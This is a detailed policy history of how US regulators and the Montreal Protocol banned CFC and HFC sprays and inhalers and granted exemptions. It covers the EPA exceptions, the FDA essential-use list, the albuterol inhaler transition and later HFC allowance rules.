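The 1978 rules had let shops sell the CFC sprays they already had. Section 610 of the 1990 law banned every sale, including the one to the final consumer, so existing stock could become unsellable. One of the largest CFC producers warned that the ban's original start date of 15 November 1992 could affect products containing up to 50,000 pounds of CFCs. Other commenters pointed out that recovering CFCs from small cans is difficult and expensive.

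The EPA had missed its own deadline for the rule by more than a year, so it set two new dates. Streamers, noise horns and consumer sales of the restricted cleaning fluids became illegal on 16 February 1993, because Congress had named those products in 1990 and their makers had known about the ban since then. Companies had until 17 January 1994 to sell the products that the EPA had added. Anyone who had already bought a banned product could keep using it.

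The ban applied only to interstate commerce, but few makers of spray cans could have avoided it by manufacturing locally, because the EPA demanded proof that a seller's components, equipment and labor had all come from the same state.

The ban on cleaning fluids for electronic and photographic equipment was harder to enforce because Congress had applied it to consumers but not to businesses. The EPA considered allowing only bulk sales, keeping the fluids out of ordinary shops, requiring signs or labels, and making sellers record every purchase. It proposed requiring records because it thought no other option could be enforced. More than 60 commenters considered the records burdensome and unnecessary, and the EPA dropped the proposal.

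Under the final rule, a seller had to display a sign warning of penalties of up to $25,000 per sale and ask each buyer for proof that it was a business. An invoice or official letter counted as proof if it included a federal employer number, a state sales tax exemption number, a local business license number or a government contract number. The seller also needed a reasonable basis for believing the proof.

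In 1978 the EPA drew this line by type of product, exempting electrical cleaners only if they were "nonconsumer" articles. The 1993 rule drew it by type of buyer, which is simpler for a shop assistant to apply but also easy to evade. Although buyers had to use the fluid in their business or resell it, a shop owner with a license number could have taken a can home, and without sales records the EPA would have had little chance of finding out.

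The check on buyers affected duster sales for only 11 months. From January 1994, no company could sell a CFC duster to anyone, and the check then applied to wipes, bottled liquids and the solvent sprays that the EPA had excepted.

### The exceptions of January 1993

The rule had 11 exceptions for sprays and other pressurized dispensers, in section 82.66 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Several named both the product and the particular CFC it could contain. The table compares them with the text in force on 4 June 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonessential Class I products and exceptions*:

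| Exception | CFC allowed in January 1993 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical products on the FDA's list | Any | Still an exception |
| Lubricants for making tablets | Any | Removed in 2001 |
| Bandage adhesives and adhesive removers | Any | Removed in 2001 |
| Skin-numbing and skin-chilling sprays | Any | Removed in 2001 |
| Lubricants, coatings and cleaners for electrical equipment | CFC-11, CFC-12 or CFC-113, as solvents | Unchanged |
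| Lubricants, coatings and cleaners for aircraft maintenance | CFC-11 or CFC-113 | Same gases, now only as solvents |
| Mold-release agents for plastic and rubber-like materials | CFC-11 or CFC-113 | Same gases as solvents; CFC-12 also allowed as a propellant |
| Sprays for spinnerettes, the nozzles that form synthetic fibers | CFC-114 | CFC-114 as a solvent; CFC-12 also allowed as a propellant |
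| CFC containers for plasma etching, which cuts circuits into silicon | Any | Removed in 2001 |
| Document preservation sprays | CFC-113 | CFC-113 as a solvent; CFC-12 also allowed as a propellant for some books |
| Red pepper sprays against bears | CFC-113 | Removed in 2001 |

Of the seven exemptions on the EPA's 1978 list, only those for electrical equipment, aircraft maintenance and mold release carried over. The exemptions for mine stench alarms, diamond-grit sprays, flying-insect pesticides and military preparedness ended. The military exemption was open-ended, and the EPA described it in 1993 as covering mainly pesticides, specialty lubricants, and maintenance sprays for aircraft and electronics.

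The exemption for electrical sprays survived, but it covered CFCs used as solvents instead of propellants. The 1978 list had allowed CFCs to propel these sprays, but the EPA now found that hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide and other gases could replace them. It had found no adequate replacement for the CFCs that dissolved grease, so a company could keep those but had to change the propellant. The ban now applied whether a spray used CFCs as a propellant or a solvent, but an exception could allow one use and not the other.

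The exception for bear sprays was the narrowest. The only known maker of these sprays argued that CFC-113 threw the pepper far enough, in a large enough cloud, to stop a charging bear, and that no other formula could. The EPA allowed the bear spray because nobody had proved a substitute effective. It refused an exception for the company's spray against human attackers because competitors already sold such sprays without CFCs. The EPA classed the CFC-113 as a solvent but also described it as propelling the pepper, so the distinction between solvent and propellant was not always clear.

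Two other exceptions were made for different reasons. Plasma etching destroys nearly all the CFC it uses, so a ban would have done almost nothing to protect ozone. Industry estimated that it would also have cost each factory several million dollars. For document sprays, the EPA considered a loss to society that was difficult to measure. Large libraries could treat books in bulk, but small archives and owners of documents too fragile to move had only the spray.

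### The 2001 revision and the text in force in 2026

The EPA had said in 1993 that it would reconsider the exceptions as substitutes spread. It proposed changes in June 1999 and issued them in November 2001, and they took effect on 14 January 2002. By then American companies could no longer make or import CFCs except for a few essential uses, and the EPA thought it very unlikely that any business was still putting significant amounts into the products concerned. None of the three comments on sprays opposed the changes.

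The revision removed five exceptions, which covered tablet lubricants, bandage adhesives and removers, skin-numbing and skin-chilling sprays, plasma etching, and bear repellents. In 1993 the maker of a chilling spray had argued that a proposed replacement would cause frostbite by cooling the skin to between −26 and −30°C, but by 2001 the EPA was satisfied that substitutes existed. The pure CFC muscle sprays that the FDA had not banned in 1978 stayed legal for almost 23 years after the last permitted shipment of the menthol version.

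The same rule extended the ban to nearly all plastic foam and to refrigerators and air conditioners that use a Class I refrigerant. NASA asked for an exception for foam in anything associated with space vehicles, but gave evidence about only one material, the insulation on the space shuttle's external fuel tank. The EPA granted an exception only for that use. Companies could sell refrigerators and certain aircraft foams indefinitely if they had finished making them by 14 January 2002, but the regulation made no such allowance for sprays.

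The EPA kept the remaining spray exceptions because of their link to HCFCs. Under the 1990 law, it could permit an HCFC in a spray only where a Class I chemical, such as a CFC, was still a legal alternative. If it removed the CFC exception for aircraft cleaners, it might therefore make the less harmful HCFC version illegal too. It planned to review the CFC and HCFC exceptions together and said it might then propose changes.

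That link probably also explains why the code now allows CFC-12 as a propellant in three products, even though the EPA found such uses nonessential in January 1993. In the December 1993 rule that put the HCFC ban into effect, the EPA considered widening the CFC exceptions so that it could allow more HCFC sprays. The final rule allowed HCFC propellants in document sprays for thick books, tightly bound documents and books with coated or dense paper. The CFC-12 exception for document sprays has the same limits, and the EPA apparently added it at the same time.

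By June 2026 the section had changed only once more, in March 2020, when the EPA apparently added polyurethane foam systems that contain any CFC. It still includes the ban on party streamers and horns, the business-only rule for cleaning fluids, and the exceptions for electrical, aircraft, mold-release, spinnerette and document sprays. Any company relying on those exceptions would have to find old or recycled CFCs.

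## How the medical exemptions were added and ended, 1979 to today

The EPA's 1993 ban on CFC sprays exempted medical products on the FDA's list of essential uses, so a company could sell a drug containing a CFC only while the FDA kept it on the list. The list grew from five entries in 1978 to fifteen by 1996. By July 2026 the FDA had removed all but one.

### Ten additions by 1996

The FDA made its ten additions under the 1978 test, which required a lack of alternatives, a substantial benefit, and a small or justified release of CFCs:

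| Added | Use |
|---|---|
| April 1980 | Anesthetics for mucous membranes, applied through a cannula |
| April 1996 | Inhalers that combine albuterol and ipratropium, two drugs that open the airways |
| Later in 1996 | Sterile aerosol talc, for fluid that cancer causes around the lungs |
| Other dates before 1997 | Inhalers containing cromolyn, nedocromil, ipratropium or atropine; nitroglycerin sprayed into the mouth; hydrocortisone acetate for the rectum; a powder of three antibiotics |

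The applicant for the antibiotic powder exemption may have learned from an earlier refusal. In 1978 the FDA rejected a powdered wound dressing, partly because a preservative would have let the maker use a hand pump. The later entry covered only a powder "without excipients", meaning without added ingredients such as preservatives, so a pump was presumably no longer a workable alternative.

The last medical exemption added was for talc. Some cancers make fluid collect between the lung and the chest wall, which makes it hard to breathe. A surgeon can look into that space through a thin scope and spray talc over its surfaces, so that they stick together and leave no space for fluid. Bryan Corp. asked the FDA to exempt its sterile talc spray, and the agency summarized the request in its proposal of 1 March 1996.

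Bryan submitted information that no other delivery system, such as an atomizer driven by compressed air, could guarantee sterility every time. It also said it knew of no suitable substitute for the propellant and that the spray would release little CFC. The FDA tentatively agreed that the spray would give many patients a benefit they could not get without a CFC.

The FDA's published reasoning is thin. The agency did not name any propellant that Bryan had tried, although it had faulted the maker of the wound dressing for the same omission. The petition may have contained more than the FDA published. Sterility inside the chest is also a better reason for an exemption than an even coating on a skin wound.

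### Why the list did not shrink

The 1978 rule did not require the FDA to review a use after listing it, and the rule set no test for removing one. Few people had a reason to request a removal, since the companies with exemptions wanted to keep them and patients wanted to keep their medicines.

Some exemptions remained after they were no longer needed. The exemption for contraceptive foams lasted until January 2003, although by then no company sold foams containing CFCs. The exemption for steroid nasal sprays lasted until August 2003. Countries in the Montreal Protocol had approved no new CFCs for these sprays since 1996, because alternatives such as pump sprays were available. In 1999, the FDA presumed that manufacturers were using up CFCs made before 1996.

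The list also came to cover more products without any amendment, because some entries described whole classes of drugs. The FDA approved the first albuterol inhalers, Ventolin and Proventil, in 1981. The 1978 entry for adrenergic bronchodilators already covered them, so their makers never had to show that albuterol needed a CFC.

The problem became a legal one after 1990. The amended Clean Air Act exempted a medical product only if there was no safe and effective alternative, but the FDA had no procedure for updating its list to account for new alternatives. The first alternative for albuterol, Proventil HFA, reached the American market in late 1996. It used HFA-134a, a hydrofluoroalkane (HFA), which contains no chlorine and does not harm the ozone layer.

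### The 1997 plan and the reaction to it

In March 1997 the FDA published an early outline of a way to end exemptions. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's division for lung drugs, described it to a House subcommittee in *Testimony on Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in Metered-Dose Inhalers (MDIs)* (1998).

The plan grouped most asthma inhalers into two classes, steroids and short-acting bronchodilators. The FDA would end the exemption for a whole class once all of these conditions held:

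- Three CFC-free products were on sale, containing at least two different drugs, and at least two of the products were metered-dose inhalers.
- Manufacturers could supply enough of them.
- Each product had been in use for at least a year, with persuasive evidence that American patients accepted it.
- There was no persuasive evidence that the products failed a significant group of patients.

Under the class approach, a drug might have kept its exemption for years after a CFC-free version went on sale, because the rest of its class was not ready. It might also have lost its exemption without having a CFC-free version, because other drugs in the class were considered good enough. The FDA also suggested a mixed approach, under which one drug could leave the list early if a CFC-free version of that drug met the conditions.

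The FDA received about 9,600 comments on its proposal, more than on almost any other in its history. Most came from patients, many of whom thought the FDA was about to take their inhalers away. Jenkins told the subcommittee that the FDA was not yet proposing to end any inhaler's exemption. One institution calculated that replacing its generic albuterol inhalers with Proventil HFA would raise its annual bill from about $25,000 to more than $200,000. The FDA replied that patents and manufacturers' decisions determined when cheaper generics would appear.

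In September 1999 the FDA proposed to judge each drug separately instead. It received only 22 comments this time, probably because the revision had addressed the worst fear, that patients would have to switch drugs. Lower publicity may also explain some of the drop.

### The 2002 standard for ending an exemption

The FDA issued its final rule on 24 July 2002, and it took effect the following January. The FDA could now remove a use if companies had stopped selling the CFC product, or if a CFC-free version of the same drug met four requirements:

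1. The CFC-free product contains the same active ingredient, enters the body by the same route, treats the same illness and is about as convenient to use.
2. Manufacturers have, or will have, enough supplies and production capacity to meet patients' needs.
3. Adequate information exists from the product's use in the United States after it went on sale.
4. Patients who medically need the CFC product are adequately served by the CFC-free version and other available products.

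If the FDA had approved the CFC drug under two or more separate applications, at least two CFC-free products had to be on sale. This was meant to preserve some competition. At the time, albuterol was the only inhaled CFC drug available as a generic.

The FDA would compare products' convenience by how portable they were, how much preparation they needed, and how much effort or dexterity they took to use. A nebulizer, which turns liquid medicine into a mist, treats asthma safely and effectively but usually needs a power source, so the agency did not count it as a replacement for a pocket-sized inhaler.

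In 1978 the FDA had refused to accept convenience as a reason to grant an exemption, but now a loss of convenience could be a reason to keep one. These positions are compatible because convenience can affect whether a drug works. A person having an asthma attack on a bus, for example, needs a portable treatment.

The fourth requirement allowed the FDA to consider whether the price of a CFC-free product effectively kept some patients from getting it. The agency would also look at who could use the product. For instance, if it had approved a CFC inhaler for children from age 6 but the replacement only from age 12, it would keep the exemption unless other information showed that younger children had an adequate treatment.

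One comment asked the FDA to keep every product on the list until its maker stopped selling it. The agency refused because some companies would never find it worthwhile to reformulate their drugs. It added a rule that, from 1 January 2005, let it remove any use that no longer met the conditions for a new listing, even if the drug had no CFC-free version. Before removing a use, it had to consult an advisory committee and hold a public meeting.

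### The stricter test for new exemptions

The 2002 rule also made the list much harder to join. In place of the "adequate showing" of 1978, a petitioner needed "compelling evidence", which the FDA defined as enough to establish a claim with reasonable scientific certainty. The conditions themselves became stricter too:

| 1978 | 2002 |
|---|---|
| No technically feasible alternative to the CFC | Substantial technical barriers to making the product without an ozone-depleting substance |
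| A substantial health, environmental or other public benefit, unobtainable without the CFC | An important public health benefit that is otherwise unavailable |
| No significant release, or a release that the consequences of refusal would warrant | No cumulatively significant release, or a release that the benefit warrants |

A company had to evaluate every available technology and explain why each would not work. Cost could count as a technical barrier only if it was prohibitive. The benefit normally had to be on the scale of saving lives, preventing serious illness or greatly improving patients' quality of life.

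Drugs in clinical trials could now join the list if the company showed a high probability of such a benefit. Previously, companies could not get CFCs for the trials they needed to justify a listing. A company still needed a second petition before it could sell the drug.

The FDA also demanded compelling evidence from anyone who petitioned to remove a use. The rules therefore protected existing drugs well and made it hard to add new ones. This difference is reasonable because patients already depended on the existing drugs and CFC production was ending. No petition for a new use seems to have succeeded since.

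### Albuterol: the substitutes and the date

Albuterol relaxes the muscles around the airways, and many people with asthma carry it to stop an attack. Americans used about 50 million albuterol inhalers a year, and about 96 percent were CFC inhalers sold as generics. In January 2003 an executive of the American Lung Association, on behalf of a group of patient and medical organizations, asked the FDA to end albuterol's exemption.

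The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005), published on 4 April, applied the 2002 standard. Several companies had FDA approval for CFC albuterol inhalers, so the standard required two substitutes. The agency chose Proventil HFA and Ventolin HFA, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had launched in 2002. It left out a third inhaler, from IVAX, which had been on sale only since December 2004.

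Nobody disputed that the new inhalers used the same drug to treat the same illnesses. The objections about convenience were minor. One person said that Ventolin HFA took more force to press, but 13 health professionals who commented reported no such problem among their patients. Another pointed out that users had to release test sprays after two weeks without using the inhaler. The old Ventolin needed this only after four weeks, but the old Proventil needed it after four days.

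A third complaint was that patients could no longer check whether the can was empty by floating it in water. The FDA answered that this test had never been accurate and could damage the can. Some patients also felt that the new inhalers were weaker, and others that they were stronger. Clinical studies had shown that the old and new inhalers worked equally well, and the agency suspected that clogged mouthpieces explained some of the complaints.

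Supply was a more serious concern, because GSK was making only about 300,000 HFA albuterol inhalers a year at its American plant. GSK and 3M, which made Proventil HFA, each said it could make 30 million a year by the end of 2005. Their combined output would have exceeded demand in the whole market, and the companies asked for the ban to start then.

The FDA chose to end the albuterol exemption on 31 December 2008. The companies had given no construction schedules or training plans, and a shortage could have been fatal for some patients. The agency also feared that if it announced a date and then postponed it, people would ignore the change. Pharmacies needed time to sell their stock of CFC inhalers, because the Clean Air Act would prohibit sales once the exemption ended. The FDA estimated that choosing 2008 over 2005 reduced the extra spending on albuterol from $9.3 billion to $6.2 billion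 in present value.

### The argument over albuterol prices

Most of the substitutes for CFC sprays in 1978 had been cheaper, but the substitutes for CFC albuterol inhalers were much more expensive. In early 2004 the average generic CFC inhaler cost about $13.50 at a pharmacy, against $39.50 for an HFA inhaler. Brand-name CFC inhalers cost $38.90, nearly as much as the HFA ones, so the price increase came more from the loss of generics than from the new propellant.

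Generic HFA inhalers would not be available until patents expired between 2009 and 2017. One speaker at the FDA's public meeting warned of as much as $5 billion in extra costs before then, falling hardest on minorities, children in inner cities, older people on fixed incomes and the rural poor. She predicted that some patients would stop using albuterol and end up in the hospital. An economist working for GSK estimated the increase at $9.87 an inhaler and $16.02 a year for each patient.

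The FDA's estimate was closer to the critics'. It expected cash-paying patients to spend about $27 more per inhaler, and about 1.25 million uninsured patients to spend about $95 more a year each. Total spending on albuterol would rise by about $1.2 billion a year. The FDA noted that most of this increase would be a transfer from patients and insurers to drug companies, so it would not be a net cost to society.

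The FDA then estimated how many inhalers people would stop buying. It multiplied the number that uninsured patients bought (5 to 7 million a year) by the price rise (130 to 140 percent) and by buyers' sensitivity to price. Research on insurance copayments suggested that a 10 percent price increase would cut prescriptions by 1 to 2 percent, but the FDA assumed a smaller drop of 0.5 to 1.5 percent. After allowing for free samples, it estimated that people would buy 300,000 to 900,000 fewer inhalers a year.

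The FDA described this as a fall of about 1 or 2 percent in total sales. That makes the effect sound smaller than it was, because the calculation assumed that the whole decline would occur among uninsured patients, which amounts to roughly 5 to 15 percent of their inhalers. The top of that range may also be too low. The FDA's worked example gave 1.2 million fewer inhalers, and the agency reduced this to 900,000 by assuming that 300,000 free samples would reach the uninsured.

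GSK had promised 2 million free inhalers and 3 million $10 coupons a year. The FDA cited research in which clinics gave 54 percent of their samples to patients, and only 9 percent of those patients were uninsured. At those rates, about 96,000 of the free inhalers would reach uninsured people. GSK also promised to freeze its price, but only until the end of 2007, a year before the generics had to leave the market.

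The FDA nevertheless concluded that the new inhalers would adequately serve patients. It reasoned that people might buy fewer spare inhalers or use more of their other asthma drugs, so lower sales would not necessarily mean untreated illness. It also relied on the companies' assistance programs, although it could not estimate how many people they would help. This reasoning was the weakest part of the decision, because the agency admitted it could not measure the effect on health, and the study it used for its price estimates had linked higher copayments to more emergency visits.

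### The FDA's case for ending the exemption anyway

Albuterol inhalers released about 1,200 metric tons of CFCs a year, about 0.1 percent of world CFC use in 1986. Each ton avoided would add about $1 million to spending on the drug. The FDA could not say how many skin cancers or cataracts ending these emissions would prevent, and several commenters argued that the number must be negligible.

The agency gave four answers. Congress had instructed it to decide whether a use was essential, not how much ozone each product destroyed. Many small exemptions could add up to a large release. Companies had spent heavily on CFC-free inhalers, and keeping the old ones on sale would discourage such investment. Finally, if the United States kept selling CFC inhalers after alternatives existed, other countries might delay their own phaseouts.

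The argument about other countries was the strongest reason for acting, because it did not depend on the amount of CFCs that albuterol inhalers released, but it was also the hardest to test. Other wealthy countries were phasing out the same inhalers at much lower cost. In 2003, manufacturers charged about $3.30 to $6.40 for the leading HFA inhalers in France, Germany and Britain, and $29 to $30 in the United States. The burden on American patients came mainly from patents and American drug prices, which the FDA had no power to change.

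The critics' best alternative was to wait for generic HFA inhalers. If those arrived only at the end of 2017, the later date the FDA considered, waiting would have released about 10,800 more metric tons of CFCs, or about 1 percent of the world's CFC use in 1986. The FDA said patients could be adequately served without generics. It did not approve the first generic HFA albuterol inhaler until February 2020.

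### What happened to costs and use

The main study of the ban's effects is Jena, Ho, Goldman and colleagues (2015), *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban on Out-of-pocket Costs and Use of Albuterol Inhalers Among Individuals With Asthma*. It used private insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for about 109,000 adults and 37,000 children with asthma. Dana Goldman also led the 2004 copayment research that the FDA used in its forecast.

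The average amount patients paid for an albuterol prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, then fell to $21 by the end of 2010. Use of generic CFC inhalers dropped steeply from late 2006, two years before the deadline, and HFA inhalers replaced nearly all of them. Researchers estimated that each $10 increase in what patients paid reduced albuterol use by about 0.9 percentage points among adults and 0.5 among children. They found no significant effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma.

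These results support the FDA's prediction that most people would switch and confirm that higher prices discouraged some use. They provide little evidence about the patients at greatest risk, because everyone in the data had private insurance. Uninsured people faced the full price increase, and the FDA had expected the whole decline to occur among them. Overall albuterol use was also falling throughout the period, which makes the ban's effect harder to isolate.

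### Seven more inhalers

In December 2006 the FDA removed seven other drugs from the list, apparently because no company still sold them with CFCs. They included ergotamine, the migraine treatment listed in 1978.

Drugs that companies still sold with CFCs were harder to remove. The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2007), a proposal published that June, covered seven inhalers. The agency argued that other CFC-free treatments already on sale seemed to provide all their important health benefits. The final rule followed on 14 April 2010, with staggered dates:

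| Drug in the inhaler | Last day of the exemption or date it ended |
|---|---|
| Metaproterenol | 14 June 2010 |
| Nedocromil | 14 June 2010 |
| Triamcinolone | 31 December 2010 |
| Cromolyn | 31 December 2010 |
| Flunisolide | 30 June 2011 |
| Pirbuterol | 31 December 2013 |
| Albuterol with ipratropium | 31 December 2013 |

In *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010), the FDA concluded that no substantial technical barriers prevented companies from making these products without CFCs. A new listing required such barriers, so an existing drug without them could lose its listing. A manufacturer that had chosen not to reformulate could no longer keep an exemption just because no CFC-free version of its drug existed.

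This meant some patients had to change to a different drug, as many had feared in 1997. But the FDA now had to examine each drug and take public comments before removing it.

### Over-the-counter epinephrine

Primatene Mist was an epinephrine inhaler that people with asthma could buy without a prescription. Epinephrine was the only drug in nonprescription CFC inhalers, according to *Epinephrine bronchodilators retain FDA essentialuse designation allowing CFCs ANPR*, a report in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet. In 1997 the FDA tentatively decided that prescription drugs should not count as alternatives to these inhalers, because some patients might not be able to get a prescription.

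By 2002 the agency had dropped this blanket protection and said it would judge epinephrine like any other drug made by several companies. It could then end the exemption once two CFC-free epinephrine inhalers were available or, from 2005, if it found that patients had other adequate treatments. It ended the exemption in a rule of 19 November 2008, which took effect at the end of 2011.

No CFC-free epinephrine inhaler was ready by that date. The FDA approved a new Primatene Mist with an HFA propellant in November 2018, almost seven years after the old one left the shelves. In the meantime, people who relied on it had to see a doctor for another inhaler or go without. Many medical experts considered prescription treatment better for asthma, but that was little help to people who could not afford a doctor, the group the FDA had wanted to protect in 1997.

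In its 2005 analysis, the FDA noted that some patients might buy Primatene instead of albuterol once albuterol became more expensive. But Primatene remained available for only three years after the generic albuterol inhalers left the market, which made matters worse for people without insurance.

### The removals of 2017 and the one remaining use

By 2015 three exempt uses were left. The FDA asked for comments on removing all three and received none about talc or atropine. The FDA (2016) then removed those two in a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose.

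The FDA removed the exemption for atropine because no company sold it with a CFC. It removed the one for talc because two CFC-free versions were available for the same use and in sufficient quantity, which meant that the sterility problem that had justified the exemption in 1996 had been solved. The FDA estimated that the manufacturer would lose at most $1 million a year in profit, and probably much less. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the removals took effect on 23 February 2017, after the White House budget office excused them from the new administration's freeze on pending regulations.

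The third use was anesthetics applied through a cannula, exempted in 1980. The FDA believed no company still used this exemption. Cetylite Industries objected that it was selling Cetacaine, an anesthetic spray with a CFC propellant, under the exemption, according to the Federal Register's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2016).

Cetacaine had been on sale since the mid-1950s without the approval that a new drug needs. In 1975 the FDA questioned the effectiveness of a similar combination of ingredients, and Cetylite asked for a hearing on its own product. When the agency listed the use in 1980, it made the exemption conditional on a finding that Cetacaine worked. By 2016 the agency still had not made that finding, and Cetylite had kept selling the spray.

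The FDA replied that Cetacaine did not qualify because the exemption covered only drugs with an approved application or permission for trials. It added that CFC-free alternatives such as lidocaine were available. Cetacaine contains benzocaine, and the FDA cited a laboratory study that found lidocaine much less likely than benzocaine to cause a dangerous blood disorder. In October 2016 the agency proposed removing the entry.

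The last remaining medical exemption was still listed on 20 July 2026 in the eCFR's *Use of ozone-depleting substances in foods, drugs, devices, or cosmetics*. It covers a type of spray for which, the FDA said in 2016, no company had an approved CFC product. The headings for steroid inhalers and bronchodilators also remain, with nothing listed under them.

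## The essential-use test in later laws on chemicals

The FDA's list determined which drugs American companies could sell with CFCs, but it did not determine who could still make the gas. The countries in the Montreal Protocol settled that question in 1992, when they adopted a test for users who would still need small amounts after general production ended. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, from the United Nations Environment Programme, sets four conditions:

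1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", including its cultural and intellectual life.
2. No available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.
3. Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimize the use and its emissions.
4. Existing stocks, including recycled material, cannot supply enough of the chemical at the right quality.

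A use is essential if it meets the first two conditions. The other two determine whether a country may make or import more of the chemical for that use. A hospital might have an essential use for a CFC but still get no new supply if it could buy recycled gas.

### How the test differs from the FDA's

| | FDA, 1978 | Decision IV/25, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the use | A substantial public benefit | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for society |
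| Alternatives | Technically feasible | Technically and economically feasible, and acceptable for health and the environment |
| Emissions | Small, or justified by the harm of refusing | As low as economically feasible |
| Existing stocks | Not considered | Must be inadequate |
| Amount | No limit | A quantity for a stated period |
| Applicant | Anyone | A national government |

The protocol's test sets a higher standard of importance than the 1978 test. In 1978, a maker of dry shampoo could argue that better morale among hospital patients was a substantial benefit, but it would have struggled to argue that the shampoo was critical for society. But the protocol's test is more lenient about cost, because an applicant can reject an alternative that is too expensive.

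A company could meet the 1978 condition on emissions by using very little gas, but under Decision IV/25 even a very small user has to show that it wastes as little as it reasonably can.

The resemblance suggests that the drafters knew the American rules, but the decision does not cite them. They may have drawn more directly on a 1991 report by the protocol's own Halons Technical Options Committee, which set out essential-use criteria a year before the meeting. Under Decision IV/26, adopted at the same meeting, countries importing recycled halons for fire extinguishers are to apply those criteria. It is unclear whether the committee had borrowed from the FDA or the EPA.

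### How countries nominate a use

A company seeking an exemption under the Montreal Protocol has to persuade its government to nominate the use, since it cannot apply directly. The government must submit the nomination at least nine months before the member countries meet, or six months for halons. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the protocol's expert advisory body, then recommends how much of the chemical the use needs and for how long. It also looks for existing stocks, ways to reduce emissions, and steps that would bring alternatives to market sooner.

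The panel reports at least three months before the meeting where the countries decide. Its later reports must also consider which approved uses should no longer qualify, a review that the FDA's 1978 rule did not require. Developing countries did not have to use the procedure until their own, later phaseout dates.

The cycle continued long after wealthy countries ended general CFC production in 1996. UNEP's *Twenty-Fourth Meeting of the Parties*, from 2012, lists a decision on nominations for 2013 and a separate exemption for CFC-113 in Russian aerospace work. UNEP's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties*, from a year later, lists decisions on the same two subjects.

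### What changes when an exemption has a yearly quantity

Companies on the FDA's 1978 list faced no limit on how much CFC they could use. After 1996, they also needed an allowance to obtain newly made CFCs. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA could authorize CFC production for medical products only if the FDA found it necessary and the Montreal Protocol permitted it.

In the allocation for 2002, for example, the FDA decided that inhaler makers needed 3,388 metric tons of CFCs. One company then found that it had overestimated its needs and gave up 356 tons, so EPA issued 3,032 tons to seven companies, from 67 tons for Sidmak Laboratories to 949 for Schering-Plough. Under the old system nobody would have had to correct the overestimate, which was more than a tenth of the national total.

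Regulators who set quantities can also close an exemption to new products before they end it for existing ones. In December 2000 the countries decided that a CFC inhaler for asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung illness, would not be essential if approved after that month, unless it met the first two conditions itself. The EPA therefore refused allowances for new inhalers whose active ingredient was already on sale in another inhaler. Albuterol stayed on the FDA's list until the end of 2008, but a company developing a new generic CFC version could no longer get newly made CFCs for it.

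One commenter objected that this would block cheaper generics without reducing CFC use, which had stayed fairly constant after generic albuterol arrived. The EPA answered that the law required it to follow the protocol, and that another version of the same drug would not give patients any additional treatment. This was a fair reading of the 1992 test, but it did not address price. Albuterol later became much more expensive, which suggests the commenter had identified a real problem, although generics already on the market could still be sold.

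Once there were allowances, the EPA had to decide what happened to unused ones. It let inhaler companies transfer them, even to companies abroad, but could refuse a transfer that might leave American patients short of inhalers. It also said that using CFCs for anything except their approved purpose was a violation.

The exemption for laboratories was much looser than the one for inhalers, for which regulators had to approve each company's quantity. The EPA extended a general exemption for laboratory and analytical work through 2005, without giving each laboratory its own allowance. From January 2002, however, the countries in the Montreal Protocol excluded tests for oil, grease and petroleum in water, tests of tar in road-paving materials, and forensic fingerprinting. Starting with a broad permission and removing uses one by one makes sense when there are many users and each needs very little.

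### The gases that replaced CFCs

The propellants that replaced CFCs in inhalers are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do trap heat. HFC-134a, which drug companies call HFA-134a, warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. HFC-227ea, another inhaler propellant, warms it about 3,220 times as much.

In July 2015 the EPA issued a ban on most aerosol uses of HFC-134a and HFC-227ea that took effect in July 2016. Cans made before then could stay on sale. The exceptions, listed in EPA's *Appendix U to Subpart G of Part 82* (2025), closely resemble the earlier CFC lists. For HFC-134a they included approved metered-dose inhalers, electrical cleaners, aircraft-maintenance sprays, mold-release agents, spinnerette sprays and document preservation sprays. Sprays for chilling the skin and removing bandages were also exempt, although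 the EPA had ended their CFC exceptions in 2001. HFC-227ea was still allowed only in inhalers.

The EPA based the HFC-134a exceptions on these products' technical and safety requirements, not on whether society needed the products. It also gave a shorter exception, until the end of 2017, to some products whose new formulations needed government review. This allowed time for the review without treating the use as permanently essential.

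The rule did not last long as a general ban, because in August 2017 a federal appeals court held that the EPA could not use this part of the Clean Air Act to make companies replace HFCs if they had already stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals. The rule's text, including its exceptions, was still in the federal code in September 2025.

### Priority allowances under the 2020 law

Congress gave the EPA clearer authority over HFCs in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020. The law cuts HFC production and consumption in steps to 15 percent of their historic level by 2036. Because it does not end them, a user without an exemption can still buy HFCs, though supplies will shrink and prices may rise.

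The law named six uses that would receive HFC allowances before all others: inhalers, defense sprays such as pepper spray, certain foams for boats and trailers, semiconductor manufacturing, mission-critical military uses, and fire suppression on aircraft and spacecraft. The EPA must review these uses at least every five years. Each must meet two conditions: no safe or technically achievable substitute will be available, and chemical makers cannot supply enough of the HFC.

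That test omits importance to society because Congress had already chosen the uses, but the criterion reappears in the petition rules for new ones. Under EPA's *40 CFR Part 84*, a petitioner must explain whether the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, "encompassing cultural and intellectual aspects", which is almost identical to the wording of Decision IV/25. The petitioner must also describe how it has minimized use and emissions.

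The protocol was meant to use up existing stocks, so under Decision IV/25 a stockpile is a reason to refuse more chemical. Under part 84, by contrast, a company can request extra allowances to build a stockpile if its supplier is about to stop production and the company cannot easily switch to another. The EPA subtracts inventory in some of its calculations, but it is trying to secure a supply for years when the gas may be hard to get.

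### The 2025 review and the position in 2026

The EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2025), the final rule of 26 August, renewed five of the six uses through 2030 and dropped defense sprays. These sprays mainly use HFC-134a, which the EPA found was plentiful on the market. Their 2025 allowances equaled 0.5 percent of the country's HFC-134a consumption in 2024, and at least one maker of bear spray had never applied for allowances.

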